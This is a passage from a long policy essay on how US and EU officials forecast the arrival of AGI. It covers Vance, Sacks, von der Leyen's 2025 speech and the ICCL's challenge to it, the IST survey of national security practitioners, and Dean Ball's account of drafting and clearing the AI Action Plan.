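Readers of the plan cannot tell which column its drafters had in mind for the last two rows. Congress would not know which measures had lost their purpose if progress slowed, or which ones the drafters would now consider too small if it sped up. Outsiders also cannot learn from an unpublished forecast that turns out to be wrong, or hold anyone responsible for it.

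The plan does make a forecast about AI's effect on work. Its introduction states, without a "may" or a probability, that AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it". That would be hard to reconcile with AI that does most paid work as well as people do. The plan's later recommendations allow for other outcomes. They include retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". In September Ball told Wiblin that he could imagine "dark futures" in which AI does both the old and the new cognitive work, leaving most people to do things for one another in something like a gift economy. He was describing a possibility, so he did not directly contradict the introduction. But if a government leaves out forecasts because they are uncertain, it should also have left out the introduction's forecast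 about work.

Officials could answer much of this criticism without saying when AGI will arrive. They could mark which measures assume rapid progress, or state what a model would have to do before an agency moves to a stricter measure. Readers could then check the reasoning. Sullivan and Feldman attempt something similar with their eight worlds, which sort policies by the futures in which they work.

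### One administration, several expectations

A printed forecast would have met another obstacle in 2025, which was that the administration's own people did not agree.

At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February, Vance compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of...'*). He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* links the speech to a view then common among Trump officials, that people were greatly overstating the dangers of AI's capabilities.

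Three months later Vance sounded less certain. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome, in a podcast episode that Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) dates to 21 May. Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, and the paper was *AI 2027*, the scenario that Sullivan had also passed around. Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise reports that Vance read it.

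Vance had read it but did not necessarily accept its dates. In the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #117*, Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change" for jobs and recalled that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. He was far more worried about security, and said that people could wake up "very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He did not say in these passages when he expected AGI.

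David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, had signed the Action Plan's introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. On 9 August he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued against one scenario, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. He observed that the leading models were instead bunched together, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", but allowed that the race was dynamic and "this could change".

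Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further in a post that called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, which quotes the post, objects that officials who say this often mean something narrow by "imminent" when pressed, yet make policy as if AGI were decades away. Krishnan was also angry when a co-creator of *AI 2027* pushed its date back, as Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

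These statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Ball also doubted that AI would take over the world overnight, and someone who expects superintelligence in five to ten years can agree that it isn't imminent. Sacks gave no date that could contradict Ball's. They disagreed most clearly about how seriously to take the prospect. Sacks thought people were exaggerating AGI, while Ball thought something beyond AGI was very likely within 20 years and compared the challenge to writing a new constitution. Ball wrote most of the plan and Sacks signed it, after many agencies had commented on the drafts. The plan contained no view of AGI, so neither man had to give up his own.

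It is therefore unclear what it would mean for this government to "believe" anything about AGI. Suppose three officials put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 70, 30 and 10 per cent. The average is about 37 per cent, which none of them believes. Whether a document said that AGI would probably arrive by then or that it probably wouldn't, it would misstate at least one official's view. The most senior person's view could be treated as the government's only if it were definite, but in May 2025 the vice president expected slow change in one field and possible collapse in another.

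All three imaginary officials put the chance above the 5 per cent threshold, though, so all three could sign the same list of cheap preparations. Readers can therefore infer very little about their forecasts from the list. If preparing costs 1 and being unprepared costs 20, a government that pays for model testing purely as a precaution against AGI must put the chance above 5 per cent, but it would pay for the same tests whether its estimate was 6 per cent or 90 per cent.

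## The view that leaders' spoken forecasts are the unreliable side

A forecast is only as good as its grounds, and leaders seldom have to show theirs. A year given in a speech may therefore be unreliable, even though it can seem more informative about when officials expect AGI than a list of precautions that take little money or effort, which reveals little. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had to show its grounds in 2025, after its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year and an Irish civil liberties group asked for the evidence.

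### How "some expect" became "we expect"

The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* on 9 April 2025, six weeks before the speech. Unlike the main American strategies, the plan uses the term AGI. It says that in two years AI models have gone from processing text to reasoning, handling several kinds of media and acting as agents. It says this trend will continue, with the next generation of frontier models "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities" towards an AGI "matching human capabilities".

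The sentence gives no year and doesn't identify who expects the leap. It also has no footnote, although the drafters cite Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, for the share of companies that had adopted AI by 2024 (13.5 per cent). "Towards" commits them to little, since a model could bring AGI closer and still leave it a decade away.

The sentence introduces the case for AI gigafactories, sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each. The best supercomputers in the EU's existing "AI factories" have up to 25,000. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for as many as five gigafactories, and an unsourced forecast helped to justify that expense. The Commission had other reasons for wanting them, including less dependence on foreign technology, so AGI was not its only justification.

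Von der Leyen gave her own forecast on 20 May, while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that the EU commits 90 per cent of its money in advance, under a budget designed in 2019 and 2020 for a world that no longer exists. Her first example was AI. During the negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In the next sentence she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle. She made the new forecast while using the failed one to show that planners should not rely on forecasts.

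Von der Leyen did not define "human reasoning" when she forecast that AI would approach it in 2026. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, describes how uneven the leading models were later in 2025. They performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Anthropic's Claude could not reliably run a small vending machine business. When von der Leyen made her forecast, people could have said that AI was already approaching human reasoning or that it was nowhere near, depending on which of these tasks they had in mind.

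The 2050 figure is just as hard to interpret, because she did not say who had believed it. It is close to the researchers' 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence, but high-level machine intelligence is a much higher standard than approaching human reasoning. If her staff took the old date from a survey of that kind and the new one from looser talk about reasoning, some of the 24-year shift came from a change in what was being forecast.

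Von der Leyen had already mentioned the new date on 11 February, at the Paris summit. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). Her forecast in May was almost the same, but she changed "some expect" to "we expect", presenting the forecast as the Commission's own view rather than other people's.

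In Paris she also counted three new generations of AI models in just over a year. If the April plan used "generation" in the same sense, its "next generation" was only months away, so the plan did contain a rough date.

The European speech and plan both leaned towards short timelines, so they do not follow the American pattern of a bold speaker and a cautious document. The speech had the clearer date, but only the plan mentioned AGI. Anyone who concludes from this case that leaders' forecasts are unreliable has to distrust the Commission's document too.

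### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked for the evidence through the EU's procedure for public access to documents. The answer took about three months, according to *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an article on the Italian news site L'Indipendente. The Commission attributed the forecast to professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and cited four people. Three were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

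Many accounts of the affair, including the open letter that followed, leave out Bengio. Including him weakens the charge that the Commission listened only to people with something to sell, but it gives little support to the forecast itself. A scientist can say that AI might approach human reasoning within a year, and mean it as a risk worth preparing for, without holding the stronger opinion that "we expect" conveys.

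The disclosure also contained a web link that, according to the ICCL, came from ChatGPT. The group complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission should have declared its use of AI. The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ reported in *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* that a Commission spokesperson replied that staff had their own GPT tool and used AI responsibly, "but there is always human oversight".

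The link also makes the forecast harder to trace, because someone may have used ChatGPT to look for sources after the ICCL's request arrived. If so, the list would show how the Commission could defend the sentence in the autumn, and the speechwriter might have relied on something else in May. The Paris speech is some evidence against this. In that speech, in February, von der Leyen attributed the forecast to other people, which fits the Commission's later account that it came from prominent outsiders.

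### The open letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published a letter asking von der Leyen to retract her statement. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and L'Indipendente counted more than 200 by 14 November. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that the signatories came from cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science. They also wanted the Commission to assess companies' claims rigorously and get independent scientific advice.

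The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" in their opening paragraphs, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* reproduces (peberanek, 2025). They described the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also worried about the Commission's roles as a regulator and customer of AI companies, which require its staff to be able to judge those companies' claims.

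The signatories' charge that the forecast was "unscientific" was easier to support than their charge that it was "inaccurate." The Commission had adopted a forecast with a date, and public remarks by chief executives are poor evidence for one. The signatories could show that von der Leyen lacked good grounds for the forecast, but they were writing in 2025 about 2026, so it was too early to call it inaccurate.

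Some of the coverage overstated her claim. MLex reported her as saying that AI would "reach human-level reasoning", when she had said "approach". Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported that the ICCL wanted her to retract a statement about superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the speech. Critics of loose talk about AI were therefore sometimes responding to a stronger forecast than she gave.

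A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that planning should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios".

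This is close to Sullivan's and Ball's position that governments can prepare without committing to a year, and it matches the purpose of von der Leyen's speech. "Approach human reasoning" is also not strictly the same as "human-level AI". But the spokesperson kept only the safe part of the forecast. In May the Commission's president gave a year, but in November the Commission said only that AI was progressing faster than people once thought. That weaker claim would have supported a flexible budget just as well, without anyone needing to ask Altman.

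### Borrowed forecasts

Kris Shrishak, who works on AI at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, see the speech as part of a wider habit. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they argue that governments turn speculation from American technology executives into policy. Their examples include the AGI sentence in the AI Continent plan and a speech in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence and endorsed Huang.

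They also say the Commission's internal chatbot will cost about €7 million over three years, and that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. They add that the Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

These costs are real, but most have little to do with AGI. An office might want a chatbot that summarises documents even if AI never improved again, and the plan justifies the extra data centres mainly by Europe's shortage of capacity compared with the United States and China. The gigafactories would have been a better example, because the plan explicitly uses AGI to justify spending on them.

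The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, explains why companies would want governments to believe in AGI. Building large models takes enormous investment, which is easier to raise if AGI seems close. Governments that accept the forecast help companies with money and favourable policies, and have an excuse to neglect the harm existing AI does. The institute cites Klein's interview with Buchanan as evidence that the Biden administration saw itself as helping American firms win a race to AGI.

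Its historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI research, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate the field, and the programme failed to meet its own goals. The episode shows that governments can spend heavily on a mistaken forecast. It is weaker evidence about where such forecasts come from, since fear of a foreign rival can lead a government to act without prompting from companies.

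The institute also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025. In it, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Commission could have consulted this survey for the field's opinion two months before the speech, and it would have been a good reason for caution. But the question was about whether current approaches would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon if they thought companies would find the missing ideas.

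Marcus is the bluntest in arguing that officials borrow their forecasts from the AI industry. He writes that the industry needs people to believe in imminent AGI to justify its valuations, and that it has "fooled a lot of people in government who aren't technical experts". He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero because language models still lacked abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, such as reliable abstract reasoning and keeping track of facts without making things up.

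His evidence came from the models of early 2025, and partly from the disappointing reception of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Negele and colleagues advise against this kind of inference and cite research suggesting that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People noticed it less because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

Marcus's explanation also fits some officials better than others. The American officials heard from companies too, but Buchanan attributed his forecast to trend lines, and Ball gave weight to what a released model could do. Either man may be wrong about AGI, but neither seems to have simply repeated a chief executive. Von der Leyen's forecast is the most clearly borrowed, because the Commission named the people it had relied on.

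### What an interested source is worth

It doesn't follow from any of this that the executives were wrong. Amodei and Altman run companies that train the leading models, so they and their staff see what new systems can do before the public does. An official who ignored everyone with a financial interest would be ignoring many of the best-informed people in the field. (Huang is in a different position, since Nvidia's main business is selling the chips.)

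A forecast can be correct and still be weak evidence if the forecaster gains by making it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will approach human reasoning next year, and then hears a chief executive predict that it will. Suppose also that the executive would predict this 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, because the prediction attracts investors either way. Hearing it should multiply the official's odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent.

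Now suppose a scientist with no stake in the answer makes the prediction, and would do so 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. That multiplies the odds by four and raises the official's estimate from 20 per cent to 50. The executive's interest makes the statement weak evidence, but it still slightly favours the prediction. The signatories had good reason to say that the Commission should have learned little from Altman, but they would have needed other evidence to show that he was mistaken.

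If the official then repeats the executive's prediction in a speech, listeners who have already heard it from the executive should stay at 23 per cent, because they are hearing the same evidence again.

An official can learn more from the companies by asking for the evidence behind their predictions. The companies' advantage is that they have seen unreleased systems and know which tasks a new model completed, how often it failed, and how much better it was than the last one. A chief executive's public remark contains only the conclusion, and the official cannot tell what the executive saw from what the executive would like investors to believe.

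One can also arrive at fairly short timelines without taking an executive's word for them. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources, including surveys of experts, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then checked whether a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms was likely to stop progress. They concluded that AI able to match people at most economically useful cognitive work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier. This supports the Commission's November position that officials should plan for fast progress. It gives no particular support to 2026, although approaching human reasoning is an easier target than the one they assessed.

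They also address the open letter's objection that AI investment is a bubble. Some people think a crash would discredit short timelines. Others reply that investors can lose their money and AGI can still arrive soon, much as the internet went on to change society after the dotcom crash. The companies' share prices are therefore a poor test of what their executives predicted.

Yet even in this careful review, a borrowed forecast can easily pass for independent support. In their introduction, the researchers quote von der Leyen's speech and the AI Continent plan, then write that governments, industry and experts increasingly assume AGI may arrive soon. But by the Commission's own account, three of the four people behind the speech were industry executives, so in that instance the government's agreement with industry is mostly not independent.

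The European Commission now has more scientists to consult. It lists Bengio as a member of its scientific panel on AI, along with Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Maksym Andriushchenko, who both helped write the RAND Europe report. It still looks to business for some expertise. In June 2026 it appointed the executive Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI, citing experience "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission" (*Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*).

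## What national security officials forecast when their names are withheld

The three explanations differ on four points: what officials believe about AGI, why documents leave it out, whether it changed any decisions, and whether the forecasts were sound. Public statements are weak evidence of what officials believe, because the officials who made them knew they might be quoted. A confidential survey reduces that problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran the most relevant one for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, which published the results in September 2026.

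### 111 people and three dates each

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The researchers started with their own professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. They offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which they expected to take 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online.

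Of the 111 respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. About a third of this group had worked in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff, and nearly half in the Defense Department. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals. The other 14 or so respondents were academics, technologists and other outside experts.

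The survey asked each person to name three years for the arrival of AGI, corresponding to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecast. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 sees a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2032 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050. Most of the spoken forecasts did not include such probabilities.

Of the 111 respondents, 19 (about one in six) gave their three years out of order. Two had reversed them, and IST swapped them back. The other 17 gave years that made sense in neither direction, so IST kept only the middle year. Those 17 middle years still count towards the headline result, although the people who gave them may not have understood what the middle year meant.

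### A best guess of 2032

The survey defined "AGI-like systems" as AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". This is broader than Klein's "almost any cognitive task", but it does not specify whether "human-level" means the level of an average person or of the best specialist. It also does not specify how independently the systems must be able to act, so a system that knows and reasons as well as people do would qualify even if it could not run a project alone.

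The median best guess for AGI's arrival was 2032, with 63 per cent of respondents expecting it by that year and 80 per cent by 2035. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2032 as before it still counts towards the 63 per cent.

The 63 per cent also depends heavily on the choice of year. Since the median is 2032, no more than half of the respondents can have named an earlier year, so at least 13 per cent named 2032. The headline figure for 2031 would have been 50 per cent at most. An example of the format in IST's appendix uses 2032 as the middle year. If respondents saw it, it could have drawn some of them towards that answer, but IST may equally have written it after seeing the results.

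The respondents' ranges were fairly narrow. The median respondent was 90 per cent confident of AGI by 2040, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release on the survey from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). That figure comes from at most 94 people, because IST discarded the outer years of the other 17.

The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, somewhat later than Ball's. Twenty respondents said that AI would never get from AGI to superintelligence. If the median covers only respondents who named a year, counting those twenty as later than everyone else would push it past 2038.

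IST's respondents were also divided over whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. Ball's case for holding back on regulation depends on such signs appearing.

Several respondents rejected AGI as a concept for policy. IST calls them a vocal minority but does not say how many there were. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the government could improve its national security capabilities without judging how likely AGI is, and some suspected companies of bending the definition to attract investment. CNAS gave similar reasons for praising the Action Plan's silence on AGI. If people with these opinions helped to draft a strategy, they would have left AGI out because they thought the term was useless, not because they were hiding a forecast.

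### Later than Buchanan, more definite than the documents

Someone whose median forecast for AGI is 2032 thinks it will probably not arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Buchanan had called something like AGI "quite likely" in that period. Some of this difference comes from definitions. Buchanan doubted that AI would be able to do nearly every cognitive task within four years, and the survey question covered all domains, so the median respondent could agree with him about the weaker systems he had in mind.

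The typical date officials gave in confidence was still no earlier than the one Buchanan had given under his own name. This fits the suspicion that officials who seek interviews about AGI expect it sooner than their colleagues do. It counts against the idea that public forecasts are more cautious than what insiders tell one another.

The respondents put a year and a probability on a defined capability, which none of the governments' documents does for AGI. People in this field can therefore make numerical forecasts about AGI, and some will when a researcher asks.

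It is harder to show that the documents left out these particular numbers, because the respondents answered 18 to 21 months after Biden signed the memorandum and 9 to 12 months after the Trump administration released its plan. Several volunteered that their forecasts had shortened even in recent months, so in 2024 the same people might have given a median of 2036 or 2040.

In January 2026 the Pentagon stated in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety a few months later, respondents were divided, with 29 per cent favouring speed, 32 per cent favouring safety and 38 per cent wanting a balance. IST did not publish the answers by department, and the respondents who had worked at the Pentagon may have been keener on speed than the others.

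### Does the government know?

Many of the survey's respondents, who come from most of the relevant departments, would disagree with the title of Klein's episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. When IST asked for the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, respondents most often named the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". Others described colleagues who were only starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier.

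These answers weaken the view that documents understate what officials believe. If most people in an agency have not absorbed the idea that AGI might be close, a strategy that omits that idea may describe the agency's view quite accurately, even if a few officials believe it, rightly or not.

However, the question was worded as though a gap existed, so a respondent who thought the community understood AI well would have had little to write. Respondents also differed on the direction of the error. One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build AI into military equipment.

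There is also a tension between the criticism and the forecasts. If the 111 respondents are typical of the national security community, then most of the community expects AGI by 2035 and can hardly be blind to it. Something has to give, and there are several possibilities:

- **The respondents are unusual.** Most of their colleagues expect AGI later or never think about it, and cautious documents reflect that majority.
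- **The respondents misjudge their colleagues.** Many officials expect AGI soon, but each assumes that the others would find the idea strange and keeps quiet. The documents would then understate what officials believe, without anyone having decided to hide it.
- **The organisations are slower than the people in them.** Officials expect AGI, but budgets, procurement rules and planning cycles carry on as before.

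In the survey's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, favour the last of these. They write that the community has largely reached the right judgement but that this has not been enough to make its institutions act. The survey cannot distinguish between the three, but it could have if it had also asked respondents when they thought their colleagues expected AGI. If respondents typically gave 2032 as their own middle year but 2045 as their colleagues', for example, officials would be misjudging one another.

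Respondents raised another problem with the word "knows". They said the government lacks the technical staff to assess AI itself and cannot independently test companies' claims. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, treated this as one of the survey's key findings. If an agency in that position expects AGI in 2032, it may only be repeating what a company told it, as the European Commission did in 2025. The same doubt applies to the respondents. IST asked when they expected AGI but not why, so the median of 2032 shows what they believe but is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

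### The 239 who did not finish

Nearly a third of the people IST invited completed the survey, which is respectable for busy officials and a questionnaire that took most of an hour. The other 239 may think differently, since someone who believes that AGI is decades away, or that the term is meaningless, has less reason to spend that long answering questions about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

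About 70 of the 111 respondents, or 63 per cent, expected AGI by 2032. If only 30 per cent of the 239 invited people who did not respond expected the same, that would add about 72 people. The share among all 350 people invited would then be about 40 per cent (roughly 142 people), and the median date would move beyond 2032.

| Hypothetical share of the 239 expecting AGI by 2032 | Resulting share of all 350 invited |
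|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 44 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 63 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 88 per cent |

A majority of those invited would expect AGI by 2032 only if at least 44 per cent of the non-respondents did, and nobody knows whether they do. They may have been sceptical or just busy, and the busiest could include officials who work on frontier AI every day and expect AGI before 2032. Even if all 350 people had answered, the results would describe only the people IST thought to invite.

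IST does not report how many respondents were still in government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, as saying that "many" respondents currently serve and that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach. The number matters because serving officials gain the most from confidentiality. A former official can forecast AGI on a podcast, as Buchanan did, so a sample of mostly former officials would reveal less about what serving officials keep to themselves.

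### The funder and the publicity

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey and partnered with IST on it, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and an early median date for AGI helps that campaign. In October 2025, the month the two organisations announced the project, the institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

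The partners did not start out neutral either. In its announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wrote of a world moving "toward artificial general intelligence" and said that its work also reflected the funder's commitment to educating policymakers about AGI. The funder was already doing so in person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum that the federation and the funder held for policymakers in the US Capitol in September 2025. Some of the survey's respondents may have attended such events, in which case the survey would partly have measured how persuasive the events were.

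None of this means that IST invented or altered the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with the questionnaire, and the report plainly describes the sample's weaknesses. It also includes results that a campaigner would not have chosen, such as the twenty respondents who rule out the step to superintelligence and the majority who put the risk of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent. Interest in the subject probably skewed who took part more than what IST reported.

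The publicity was less careful than the report. IST had asked respondents for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The press release said that 33 per cent of respondents expected it to happen, which is a different claim. At the launch event, according to Mauro, the lead author said that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although at least half of them had put the probability at 33 per cent or lower. In this small case, the written report was more cautious than the spoken account, and more accurate.

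The press release also said that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority was about 34 people, or 61 per cent of the 56 who gave definite answers to both relevant questions and 31 per cent of the sample.

IST's press release also said that a strong consensus for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers had not led to broad public calls for it. If so, officials would be holding back in public on at least one question about AI. The evidence for this is limited. It comes from the 42 respondents who chose to answer the section on cybersecurity, of whom 93 per cent favoured some kind of regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks. Only 26 per cent picked mandatory requirements across all sectors, while the others preferred rules for particular sectors or a mixture. The survey had no question about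 whether respondents had expressed these views in public.

IST's claim that its dates are close to those of professional forecasters also needs care. It compares them with a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower bar than human level in all domains. A panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave much later dates, though for a different milestone.

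The timing probably affected the dates too. IST opened the survey soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that prompted Vance's call with AI executives, and closed it just before a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. The lead author said she was sure those incidents would have influenced the results. The median of 2032 might have been later in a March survey and earlier in a September one, so it is best read as reflecting respondents' views during the spring and early summer when the survey ran.

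### Two other surveys of the foreign policy world

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation, opened its own survey on the same day as IST's and also promised not to attribute answers by name. The survey closed on 16 June with 362 responses, and CFR published the main findings on 30 July. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR invited its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes abroad, a different group from IST's. Of the 232 respondents who gave details about themselves, 12 per cent (about 28 people) worked in a national government, and two-fifths were 65 or older.

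The Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked about "frontier AI capabilities" in 2035 and told respondents to treat the frontier as a moving target. It did not ask when AGI would arrive, so the results can neither confirm nor refute a median of 2032. Much like the wording of the Biden memorandum, this wording leaves the timing of AGI open, and a respondent could answer every question without revealing whether they expected AGI in 2030 or never.

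The main question was how many actors would be able to build frontier systems in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. Forty-six per cent of respondents leaned towards a few actors and 54 per cent towards many. Only 10 per cent placed themselves near the middle. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected a few actors to keep control of the frontier, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

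Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have disagreed about whether AI will keep improving mainly through larger models and more computing power, which few can afford, or may have understood the question differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* presents the disagreement about scale as the likely explanation and omits the other possibility. Neither opinion about scale implies a date for AGI. Someone who expects cheaper methods to spread frontier AI to dozens of countries could also expect those methods to bring AGI sooner.

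Only 5 per cent of CFR's respondents expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, which bears on the complaint that institutions are falling behind. CFR's funder was the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, so the pessimism in IST's survey does not come only from people whom IST and the Future of Life Institute could reach. But CFR asked about regulators, courts and civic bodies in many countries in 2035, and these can fall behind a technology even if the people who run them know how fast it is moving.

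A survey by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, is more useful for dates. The Atlantic Council questioned strategists and foresight experts around the world in the fall of 2025, according to its *Welcome to 2036* (2026). IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 58 per cent of them expected AGI by 2036. Among IST's respondents, 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The Atlantic Council's respondents answered at least four months earlier than IST's and were not mainly American officials, either of which could explain some of the difference. But IST did not recruit them, and most of them still expected AGI within about ten years. IST's choice of respondents may therefore have raised its percentages, but it is unlikely to be the only reason that most of its respondents expect AGI by the mid-2030s.

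## What drafting and clearance do to a forecast

The US government's AI strategies contain no dates for AGI, although some of its officials will give a survey team three. A date could drop out at several points between a drafter's first thoughts and the president's approval. Dean Ball has described that process in two exit interviews, in much more detail than Buchanan or Sullivan. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025) recorded the first for *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, on his last day at the White House. The second, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, followed a few weeks later.

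### From the order to the president's desk

The Action Plan began with an executive order that President Trump signed in the first days of his second term. Ball summarised the president's objective for the plan as "Achieve American AI dominance." That objective concerns how the country can get ahead, so the drafters could carry out the order in full without forecasting when AGI will arrive.

On the second or third day, the White House gave the lead role to its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP controls no budget and cannot give agencies orders, but it "held the pen", meaning it kept the master copy and decided which changes went in. Ball held the pen himself for most of the process.

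The first draft was complete by late April or early May 2025, when it existed on only a few people's computers. Ball had done most of the research before he joined the government, and he drew on some of the roughly 10,000 public comments. He estimated that the draft was about three-quarters the same as the plan published in July.

Clearance took the next two and a half months, and Ball found it much harder than writing the draft. He had some freedom to design the process because the plan recommended actions rather than ordering them. Each objective in the plan has a paragraph of explanation followed by a few recommended actions, and he sent agencies only the objectives that concerned them. Letting the whole government comment on everything would have invited leaks, delays and objections from career staff he knew nothing about. The Commerce Department, which the plan mentions throughout, saw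 nearly all of it. He compared the result to 20 or perhaps 40 reviews running in parallel, and he used AI to anticipate agencies' objections.

Agencies asked for wording changes throughout. Some requests corrected technical errors or reduced a task to fit an agency's staff and budget. Others came from agencies that wanted to be mentioned in every bullet point. When two agencies wanted incompatible changes, the person drafting the document decided between them. Ball considered this a large part of OSTP's power.

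White House offices received the complete plan about a month before its release. Agencies saw the complete text only at the last minute and had to approve only their own parts. Ball mentioned legal review among the sensible steps on the way to the president's desk, but he didn't describe any changes the lawyers made.

### How a date could disappear

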